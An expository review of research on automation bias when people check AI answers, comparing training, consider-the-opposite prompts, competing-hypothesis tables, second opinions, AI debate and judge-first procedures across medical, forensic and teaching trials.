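Training for AI users usually covers what the systems can do and how to question their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how doctors with such training respond to wrong advice. The 44 physicians in the study, which took place in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

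Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where they appeared.

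Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen cues with 72 physicians who had all received AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A traffic light can mark which answers to doubt, which training given in advance cannot do. The trial shows that trained physicians still had room to improve, but it did not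 separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

Comparisons of trained and untrained people are rarer and less direct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups could revise their identifications after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets responded more to good reasons for confidence, such as a system's error rate and how thoroughly it had been tested. The researchers suggest that the cadets' training may be the reason, but they did not test this, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

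*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared people who took a lesson, in which they role-played the training of a language model, with people who did not. The lesson raised overall scores on an AI literacy scale from 51.4 to 55.2, with clear gains in understanding AI concepts. On recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them, trained participants scored 5.53 and the others 5.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can apparently learn how an AI works without getting noticeably better at recognising its attempts to persuade them, which is the part of AI literacy that matters most when the AI is wrong.

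The EU's AI Act relies partly on awareness. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as a duty only to tell overseers that the bias exists and what may cause it. A paragraph in the instruction manual might then be enough to comply formally. Stronger measures could lead overseers to discount the system's output too heavily and lose the benefit of its correct answers.

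There is little evidence that knowing about a bias is enough to change decisions. In an experiment by Arzy and colleagues, warning senior doctors about misleading information did not help them, and Sherbino's seminar, which offered more than a warning, had no measurable effect. The videos tested by Morewedge and colleagues reduced bias on tests, but they also taught countermeasures. A trial of such training for people who review AI answers is still missing. It would randomly assign reviewers to training or no training, show them a realistic mix of right and wrong AI answers some weeks later, and count both the errors they accept and the correct answers they reject.

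Reviewers may gain more from learning about the particular system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. To do this, an insurer could adapt Mamede's work with lookalike diseases by showing its reviewers pairs of similar claims, one that the AI judged correctly and one it did not, and having them work out which details in the file distinguish the two. The insurer would need separate lessons for each kind of claim and, as with a checklist, new ones whenever the model changed.

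## Making people consider other answers

A trained reviewer still has to remember to doubt an answer. The alternative is to ask reviewers in every case for a competing answer, or for reasons against the first one. The table shows four ways of doing this for the flooded-kitchen claim, in which the AI attributes the flooding to a slow leak.

| Method | Example | Who supplies the alternative |
|---|---|---|
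| Ask why the first answer might be wrong | "What speaks against a slow leak?" | The reviewer |
| Ask for rival answers | "What else could have flooded the kitchen?" | The reviewer, a printed list or an AI |
| Require a table of evidence against several hypotheses | Check each document against a leak, a burst joint and a failed hose | The reviewer |
| Have someone else argue the other side | A colleague or a second AI makes the case for a burst joint | Another person or machine |

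An alternative answer is most useful when it comes from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes as the first one. A doctor looking for objections to her own diagnosis can draw only on the knowledge that led her to it. A reviewer checking an AI's answer is more independent at first, but loses some of that independence by reading the AI's argument before looking for objections.

### Reasons against the first answer

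In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested the first method in two experiments. One was on how people judge new evidence about the death penalty, and the other was on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias. This fits the poor record of instructions to be careful, which don't specify what to look for.

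Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the method on experts. An experimenter drove a dented ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and the others about 5,000, then asked each what it was worth. Half of the experts first had to give arguments against his figure. The table gives their average estimates in marks.

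| | Heard 5,000 | Heard 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no reasons | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Gave reasons against the figure | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

The gap shrank by two-thirds, although there were only 15 experts in each group. But when the experimenter asked for reasons, he mentioned a friend who thought the figure was too high (or too low). The experiment cannot separate the effect of this hint from the effect of giving reasons, and someone reviewing an AI's answer seldom gets such a hint.

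A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better estimates. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Giving reasons moved the estimates of the experts who had heard 5,000 slightly closer to 3,300 but further from 4,500.

In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing a figure of 20% or 80%, supposedly chosen at random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and some listed none. Listing reasons for an event raised the estimates and listing reasons against it lowered them, even when the figure had already pulled the estimates the same way. Listing reasons did not significantly change the gap between the estimates of students who had seen 80% and those who had seen 20%.

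The method therefore seems to push a judgment in one direction, which helps only if the judgment erred in the opposite direction. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that it can distort an accurate judgment when people correct for an influence that doesn't exist.

The effect on anchoring has held up in a much larger sample. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues recruited 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom online for *Designing to Debias* (2020). Participants saw a high or a low figure before setting a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rating an employee's performance. Giving two reasons why the figure was wrong narrowed the gap between the high-figure and low-figure groups from 20.0 to 13.8 days for the deadline, and from 18.6 to 9.8 points out of 100 for the rating. The researchers again told participants whether the figure was too high or too low. Neither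 task had a right answer, so the experiment could measure the figure's influence but not accuracy.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports a large average anchoring effect (Hedges' *g* = 0.825) and smaller effects where researchers tried to counter the bias. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, also found that debiasing reduced anchoring, while paying people for accuracy made little or no difference. Its results fit poorly with the theory that an anchor brings to mind mainly facts that agree with it. That theory led Mussweiler's team to the method, which may work for some other reason.

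In the same experiment, less informative anchors had less influence. An answer from an AI that is usually right is highly informative, so it should be a strong anchor, and it is partly sensible to give it a lot of weight.

### Rival answers

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed that considering any plausible alternative to an answer is enough, even if it isn't the exact opposite, because thinking of one alternative leads people to imagine others. They tested this in three experiments in which people explained hypothetical outcomes. If they are right, a claims reviewer who thinks of a failed appliance hose may go on to think of a burst joint.

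But thinking of the right answer doesn't ensure that people choose it. In the Berlin experiment on lists of diagnoses, Kämmer and colleagues told one group only to write down and rank the diagnoses they were considering. These students listed the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, barely more than the 49% for students without the instruction. They also ordered no more tests than those students did, so they had no extra evidence to help them choose between diagnoses. The Irish students who reflected also had difficulty choosing the right diagnosis once they had thought of it.

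### The backfire from asking for many alternatives

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports two experiments in which asking people for many alternatives worked less well than asking for a few. The experiments tested hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The experimenters told most of them who had won, but told some that it was the British and others that it was the Gurkhas. Some students then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

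In the first experiment, with 56 students, those asked for two ways gave the other side a 45% chance of winning on average, and those asked for ten gave it 24%. In the second, 79 students were asked for the probability of the outcome they had read about.

| Group | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned who won, listed two alternatives | 54% |
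| Learned who won, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternative outcomes listed 8.8 on average and rated the task's difficulty at 6 out of 7, while those asked for two rated it at 3. Sanna and colleagues argue that people treat the difficulty as evidence that there are few other outcomes, so the known outcome starts to look inevitable. A reviewer who has to list ten objections to an AI's answer might run out after four and conclude that the answer is sound.

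In this experiment, the group that listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from the group that listed none. Nagtegaal and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that two reasons reduce hindsight bias, which is partly why they asked for only two. The experiment is evidence against asking for many alternatives, but it offers little support for asking for a few.

The backfire itself is also open to doubt. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that a related paper on subjective ease was retracted because its data were invalid. The notice held Sanna alone responsible and cleared his co-authors. *When Debiasing Backfires* was not retracted, but the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues against relying on it in a Replication Index blog post, *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021). He examined nine effects from Sanna's unretracted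 papers on the ease of thinking of examples, and all nine exceeded one standard deviation, much more than other researchers usually find. Schwarz replied that he had no reason to doubt that the pattern would replicate, since it agreed with many other studies, but that he had not been present when the hindsight experiments were run.

The broader theory, which predicts that people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by what the examples are, also has a mixed record. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined results from 142 papers. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), it found a moderate effect of about 0.4 even after correcting for unpublished null results, but a replication with a large, nationally representative sample failed.

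Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, failed to repeat the original finding with 661 people. In another experiment, closer to a reviewer's task, they asked 343 eyewitnesses to give different numbers of reasons for their identification of a suspect, and the number made no difference to their confidence. These reasons supported an answer, so the result doesn't rule out that asking for reasons against one could backfire. In the Irish trial of structured reflection, room for more alternatives made little difference to accuracy.

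Limiting the list to two or three alternatives is still sensible, because it saves time and the first few are probably the best. Adding weak candidates may also do harm, because an answer often looks more likely beside implausible alternatives.

### Suggestions before the doctor begins

Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues tested whether showing doctors alternative diagnoses works better before they have settled on an answer. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2015), 297 family doctors diagnosed nine simulated patients online. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses after they read the patient's complaint and before they asked for more information. A second group gave a diagnosis first, then saw which other diagnoses they could not yet rule out. A third group had no help.

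The early list raised accuracy by about six percentage points and the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31% (95% confidence interval 3% to 66%). The late list raised the odds by 10%, which could be due to chance. Doctors with the early list did not ask for more information, so they probably interpreted what they had differently. The benefit did not depend significantly on how hard the case was.

The result suggests that alternatives work better before an answer than after it. The early list was significantly better than no help, but the estimates for the early and late lists overlap a good deal, and the trial did not show that the early one was better. In a later simulation, 34 family doctors saw actors playing patients, first without and then with a computer system that made early suggestions. Their accuracy rose from about 50% to 58%, but practice may explain some of the rise because they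 all used the system second.

In both experiments, the doctors were given a list that did not depend on their first guess, which made it more independent than any list they could write themselves. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict as soon as she opens a file is closer to the doctors who received the list late. An insurer could instead show her five possible causes of the flood first, preferably not drawn up by the same AI, and show her the AI's choice among them later.

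### Tables of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more demanding method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses and all the important evidence, then marks whether each item fits or contradicts each hypothesis. She discards evidence that fits every hypothesis, because it doesn't help her choose between them. She favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Here is a short version for the flooded kitchen.

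| Evidence | Slow leak | Burst joint |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe is old | Fits | Fits |
| Stain on the wall | Fits | Contradicts |
| Plumber's invoice for a burst joint | Contradicts | Fits |
| No mould in the photographs | Contradicts | Fits |
| Normal water bills | Contradicts | Fits |

The AI cited the pipe's age as evidence of a slow leak, but old pipes also burst, so the age doesn't help distinguish between the two. Structured reflection considers one diagnosis at a time and could miss this. But counting contradictions treats all evidence as equally strong. It also counts the missing mould and the normal bills as two separate objections, even though both might have the same explanation, for example that the leak began recently.

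Trials with analysts have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned ACH with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. Both groups judged the probability of several hypotheses in a task with a calculable right answer. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and came closer to adding up to 100%.

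In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the written reasoning of 50 analysts who were randomly assigned to use this method (ACH) or not. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent. An earlier study of 24 people by Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced this bias only among those without professional experience of analysis.

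The analysts may not have really used ACH, and a short task with tidy probabilities may not resemble their work. Both points partly defend the method, but an organisation adopting it would have to expect its reviewers to skip steps too. The analyst also supplies everything in the table, so if she misjudges what a stain means, the table will contain the same misjudgement.

Mandel's team got far better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the judgments of several analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging works because different people make partly different mistakes, which cancel out.

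### Second opinions from people and machines

An AI reviewer could easily get a second opinion by asking another model. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how independent such opinions are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and the more accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them.

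To see the drawback of this, suppose two AIs each judge the same 1,000 claims, each is right on 900, and the reviewer looks closely only where they disagree.

| | Errors are independent | AIs share 60 of their 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the AIs disagree | 180 | 80 |
| First AI's errors among them | 90 | 40 |
| First AI's errors on which both agree | 10 | 60 |

In both columns, the first AI is wrong in half of the disagreements, so a disagreement is equally worth investigating in both. Agreement is much less reassuring when the AIs share errors. The reviewer would miss 60 errors instead of 10, and might be more confident in those wrong answers because two systems had agreed.

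Second opinions can also make people trust good advice less. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin showed people an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared, overreliance fell but underreliance rose, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, overreliance sometimes fell without a rise in underreliance. But this works only if people ask when they need a second opinion, and their own confidence is a poor guide to when they do.

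The instructions given to a second model matter too. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, identified 17 roles for language models in 113 papers on human decisions, then compared several roles on real diagnostic cases and found that the role can change a model's output. A model asked to check a diagnosis may therefore disagree with one asked to make it, even if both are the same model with the same information. Chappidi and colleagues also point out that researchers who propose a new role for AI often do not compare it with existing ones.

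### Machines that argue the other side

A devil's advocate objects to an answer whether or not it is wrong, so its objection is only as informative as the evidence in it, whereas disagreement from an independent second adviser is itself a sign of a possible error. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that a language model that argued against the AI's recommendation could help groups of people rely on the AI more appropriately, without adding much to their perceived workload. The objections came from a different system than the recommendation, so they were somewhat independent of it.

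An AI can also explain why it chose its answer over another. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues had an AI predict what a person would probably choose and explain how its own choice differed. Among 628 participants, those who saw these explanations later made better decisions on their own than those who saw ordinary ones, and they were no less accurate while using the AI. But the AI supplied both of the answers being compared, and its explanation was meant to correct the person's likely mistake. If the AI were wrong and the person right, the explanation would argue against the correct answer.

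In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had a language model argue both for and against factual claims. Seeing both sides reduced overreliance on the model compared with seeing a single explanation, but people did not judge the claims significantly better than when they read passages found by a search engine. The passages came from outside the model, so they did not share its errors.

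The AI can also withhold its recommendation and give evidence for and against each possible answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that this made decisions more accurate than a recommendation did and reduced reliance on the AI, with a small rise in underreliance. The reviewer forms the answer without an AI verdict to anchor on, but the AI still selects and weighs the evidence.

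Language models can produce alternative options. *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making* tested three small models, much weaker than those of 2026, on 106 requests for advice posted on Reddit. The models produced distinct options, including some that no human reply had mentioned. The test assessed the options but not whether they helped anyone choose better.

### Debate before a human judge

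In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested this with contested claims about COVID-19. Judges who heard two AI advisers on opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than judges who consulted one. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 5% for sceptics.

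Earlier experiments used long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after an AI debate, compared with 60% with no help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, presumably because a true answer is easier to defend against a capable opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard only one expert.

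That single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison favors debate. A reviewer who accepted everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time. Debate would improve on this only if it made the judge more accurate than the AI, on questions the judge may be unable to answer alone. The experiments also guaranteed that one side defended the right answer, whereas two copies of the same model could argue over a cause without either having thought of the true one.

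*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) suggests that the evidence quoted in a debate may matter more than the arguments. In the experiment, people who had not read a long text saw one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short passages that other people had picked from the text did.

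## Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can supply the competing answer herself if she writes it down before the AI's answer influences her. In a judge-first procedure, she studies the case, records her judgment, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or revises her judgment. In an AI-first procedure, she sees the AI's answer along with the case.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer should prevent reviewers from anchoring on it. It also keeps the two judgments independent, so a disagreement between them is a useful sign of error. But reviewers may anchor on their own answers instead, a danger that de Brito Duarte and Campos described.

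### The order of information in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when one piece of evidence arrives before another. Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy*, randomly assigned 52 cardiology residents in the Netherlands to read either the ECG or the patient's history first in 12 ambiguous cases of chest pain. They gave a diagnosis after the first item and again after seeing both.

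| | ECG first | History first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the first item (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy after both items | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Seconds spent on the ECG | 64 | 40 |
| Seconds spent on the history | 65 | 61 |

The residents who started with the ECG recorded a poor initial diagnosis about half the time, but this did not stop them from catching up completely after they read the history. Across both groups, residents who spent longer on the second item improved more (a correlation of 0.60). But the ECG-first group had good reason to revise, because the history contained much more information than the tracing and their average confidence before reading it was only 54 out of 100. A reviewer who has studied a whole file and feels sure of her answer may be less willing to change it.

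The history-first group read the ECG in about a third less time and gained almost nothing from it. Tio's team think that knowing the history made the tracing easier to interpret. They cite experiments by Hatala and colleagues in which doctors read ECGs more accurately after a history that pointed to the right diagnosis than after one that pointed to a different diagnosis or no history at all. In much the same way, an AI's answer probably helps the reviewer see what is there when the answer is right and misleads her when it is wrong.

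### Evidence before the suspect

Some forensic laboratories use sequential unmasking, which requires an examiner to analyze and document the crime-scene evidence before she sees the suspect's sample. She may change her analysis afterwards if she records the changes. The rule is meant to prevent bias, because an examiner who has already seen a suspect's clear fingerprint may see the features she expects in a blurred print from the crime scene.

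In the letter *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson, Meissner and four other researchers (2015) argue that requiring examiners only to record changes is too lenient, because a record makes a biased change visible without preventing it. They suggest that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, allow additions but no deletions, or have examiners state their confidence at the start. Under the last option, an examiner could reverse a confident judgment only after a second examiner reviewed it blind, or could not reverse it at all.

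The reasoning behind the rule is stronger than the evidence for it. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had made substantive revisions after seeing the suspect's sample. One error cannot establish that the revisions caused it, or how often such revisions correct a mistake. Their letter cites no trial in which examiners who followed the rule reached more accurate conclusions.

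There is better evidence for the problem the rule addresses. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They judged a candidate to look more like the perpetrator when they believed the software had given it a higher similarity score, although the experimenters had assigned the scores at random. All the candidates were innocent, but 74% of participants in this task identified one as the perpetrator.

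Courts have also begun to consider whether a reviewer knew the first answer before checking it. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes a 2024 Oregon ruling that barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions. The second examiner had known those conclusions before starting, as does a reviewer who reads an AI's answer and then approves it.

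AI review should probably not copy the limits on revision. The suspect's sample is there to be compared with the evidence, but the AI's answer is a second opinion that may be better than the reviewer's, and its value would be lost if she couldn't change her mind. Recording her confidence is easier to adopt, because an insurer could send a claim to a colleague whenever a confident reviewer disagreed with the AI.

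### Moving part of the way

Psychologists measure how much people use advice by how far they move towards it. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, use a version of this "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its estimate. Algorithm aversion can lower the weight, and Green and Chen note that people tolerate errors by algorithms less than errors by other people. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) add in *Who Goes First?* that people who have already answered may resist changing because they have put effort into the first answer, dislike contradicting themselves, and look for evidence that they were right. In one study the paper cites, people regretted decisions more when they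 had reversed them, even though reversing had improved the results.

Suppose the reviewer of the flooded-kitchen claim estimates the repairs at $4,000 before seeing the AI's estimate of $8,000. She gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3 and settles on $5,200. Whether this helps depends on the true cost.

| True cost | Error of her first estimate | Error after moving 30% of the way | Error if she adopts the AI's estimate |
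|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,200 | $5,000 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $1,200 | $4,000 |
| $6,000 | $2,000 | $800 | $2,000 |
| $8,000 | $4,000 | $2,800 | $0 |

Her compromise is more accurate than both original estimates if the true cost is between $4,600 and $6,600. Below that range she should have kept her own figure, and above it she should have taken the AI's.

She cannot know the true cost of a single claim, but over many claims the best weight depends on who is usually more accurate. Suppose that her errors and the AI's are independent, that neither estimates too high or too low on average, and that her typical error (the standard deviation) is $2,000 and the AI's is $1,000. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of *w*, the typical error of her final estimates is the square root of (1 − *w*)² × 2,000² + *w*² × 1,000². A weight of 0.3 reduces her typical error from $2,000 to about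 $1,430. Adopting the AI's figures would reduce it to $1,000, and the best weight, 0.8, would reduce it to about $890. If her typical error were $1,000 and the AI's $2,000, the best weight would be 0.2, and a weight of 0.3 would be close to it.

So discounting advice does harm mainly when the adviser is better than the person advised. The example also shows how judging first can help. Combining two estimates beats the better one only if their errors differ enough to partly cancel, and a reviewer who has already seen the AI's figure is likely to repeat some of its error. If she can only approve or refuse the AI's answer, she cannot move partway toward it, so she discounts it by refusing to switch from her own.

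### Early experiments with AI advice

Green and Chen asked 1,156 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 people under one of six conditions. In one condition, participants saw a statistical tool's prediction from the start. In another, called "update", they made their own prediction first, then saw the tool's and predicted again. Buçinca and colleagues later included a condition of the same name among their forcing functions. The scores below are one minus the squared error, so 1 is perfect.

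| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Tool's prediction shown from the outset | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judged first: before seeing the prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judged first: after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judging first gave the best results of any condition in both settings, but it was barely better than showing the prediction from the start (effect sizes of 0.03 and 0.05). People were still less accurate than the tool. Green and Chen did not separate cases where the tool was right from cases where it was wrong.

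The participants in the third row had not yet seen the tool's prediction for the person in question, but they did far better than people who never saw the tool, and almost as well as those who saw its prediction from the start. More than two-thirds of the gain over having no tool therefore came before they saw its advice on the case at hand. Green and Chen think participants learned from the tool's predictions on earlier cases. If so, a reviewer's first answers may gradually come to resemble the AI's, errors included, which would make those answers less useful as a check.

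In another early experiment, Fogliato's team had people predict re-arrest and found no difference between those who judged before seeing the AI's answer and those who judged after. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the results by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who had the same information. It concluded instead that those who judged first came closer to relying on the AI the right amount.

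Fogliato and colleagues then studied specialists instead of online workers. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The AI flagged a finding as present when its confidence reached 60%. This cutoff made it possible to test the flag's influence.

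| AI's confidence in the finding | Radiologists who reported it, AI-first | Radiologists who reported it, judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

The AI's confidence was almost the same in both rows, so the larger increase in the AI-first group suggests that the flag itself influenced their diagnoses. The effect came mostly from findings not critical to the animal's health. When the AI flagged a critical finding, 67% of AI-first diagnoses and 65% of judge-first diagnoses agreed with it.

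The judge-first radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's verdict, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with it. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion. They may have anchored on their own first answers, or they may have sensibly distrusted the AI, since only 52% of its flags were correct. Overall accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group, 90% for the judge-first group and 94% for the AI alone. The experiment had too few radiologists to reliably detect such a small difference between the two groups.

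### Trials with language models

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them on diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The AI-first group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The judge-first group answered with the help of ordinary reference works, pasted their answers into the chat, and read the model's analysis and its comparison of the two views before revising.

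The AI-first group scored 85% and the judge-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the judge-first group to 7.6 points in favour of the AI-first group). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would matter most to a patient. The model alone scored 87% on average, so physicians stood to gain by relying on it more. Everett and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, so the trial cannot show whether judging first protected physicians from the model's mistakes.

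The judge-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. Afterward, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Some of this improvement may have come from a second look at the case, since no group revised its answers without the AI.

The trial's procedure also had a practical flaw, because in judge-first cases the model saw the physician's first diagnoses before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of judge-first cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases, where it had not seen them. The model had apparently anchored on the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them, so its agreement was little evidence that the physician was right. Having the AI finish its answer before it receives the reviewer's would fix this.

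*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the missing split between correct and misleading advice, though with trainee teachers instead of doctors. Yan randomly assigned 240 students at a Chinese university to judge first, to see the AI's advice first, or to work without AI. The students read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained one plausible error. In one scenario, for instance, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. Both AI groups answered twice, so a second look alone cannot explain the difference between them.

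The table shows Yan's results beside those of Fogliato and colleagues, who reported the split for the findings where they expected radiologists to agree most.

| | Radiologists, AI-first | Radiologists, judge-first | Trainee teachers, AI-first | Trainee teachers, judge-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% | 37.3% | 53.5% |

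In both experiments, people who judged first did better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. For the radiologists, judging first would lower total accuracy if the AI were right more than about 67% of the time. For the trainee teachers, that threshold would be about 94%. Both thresholds are fragile because they depend on small differences in the first row. After adjustment for baseline scores, Yan's judge-first group had 18% lower odds of a right answer when the advice was right, a loss of four or five percentage points instead of one. This difference could be due to chance, but a loss of that size would lower the teachers' threshold to about 78%.

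The evidence that judging first protects against bad advice is much stronger. Judge-first participants copied the misleading recommendation completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% in the AI-first group. With misleading advice, the judge-first group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of students without AI, while the AI-first group did clearly worse than those students. Judging first therefore seems to preserve what people could have worked out on their own, without adding to it.

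### Whether people revise

Two medical studies in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer suggest that how readily people give up their first answer varies widely. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's recommendation. They disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 79% of those. The switch was right 96% of the time. Doctors who disagreed with the AI gave up a correct diagnosis in only 13 cases. Professors of otology switched less often (66%) than junior residents (80%).

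*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a disease of the esophagus, found that examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended up wrong in 16% of cases. In 8% of cases, they corrected a wrong first decision after a correct suggestion. Non-experts were more likely than experts to benefit from a correct suggestion.

Neither study had an AI-first group, so they cannot show which order is better. Together with the radiologists' 5%, they suggest that the rate of self-anchoring is not fixed. The ear doctors' AI was right in at least 379 of their 499 disagreements with it, while almost half the flags from the radiologists' AI were wrong. This difference in reliability may explain part of the variation.

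### Time and ability

Neither experiment with specialists found that asking for two judgments doubled the time. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. Everett's physicians took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six participants who had departed from the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds, or 15%, and made it statistically significant.

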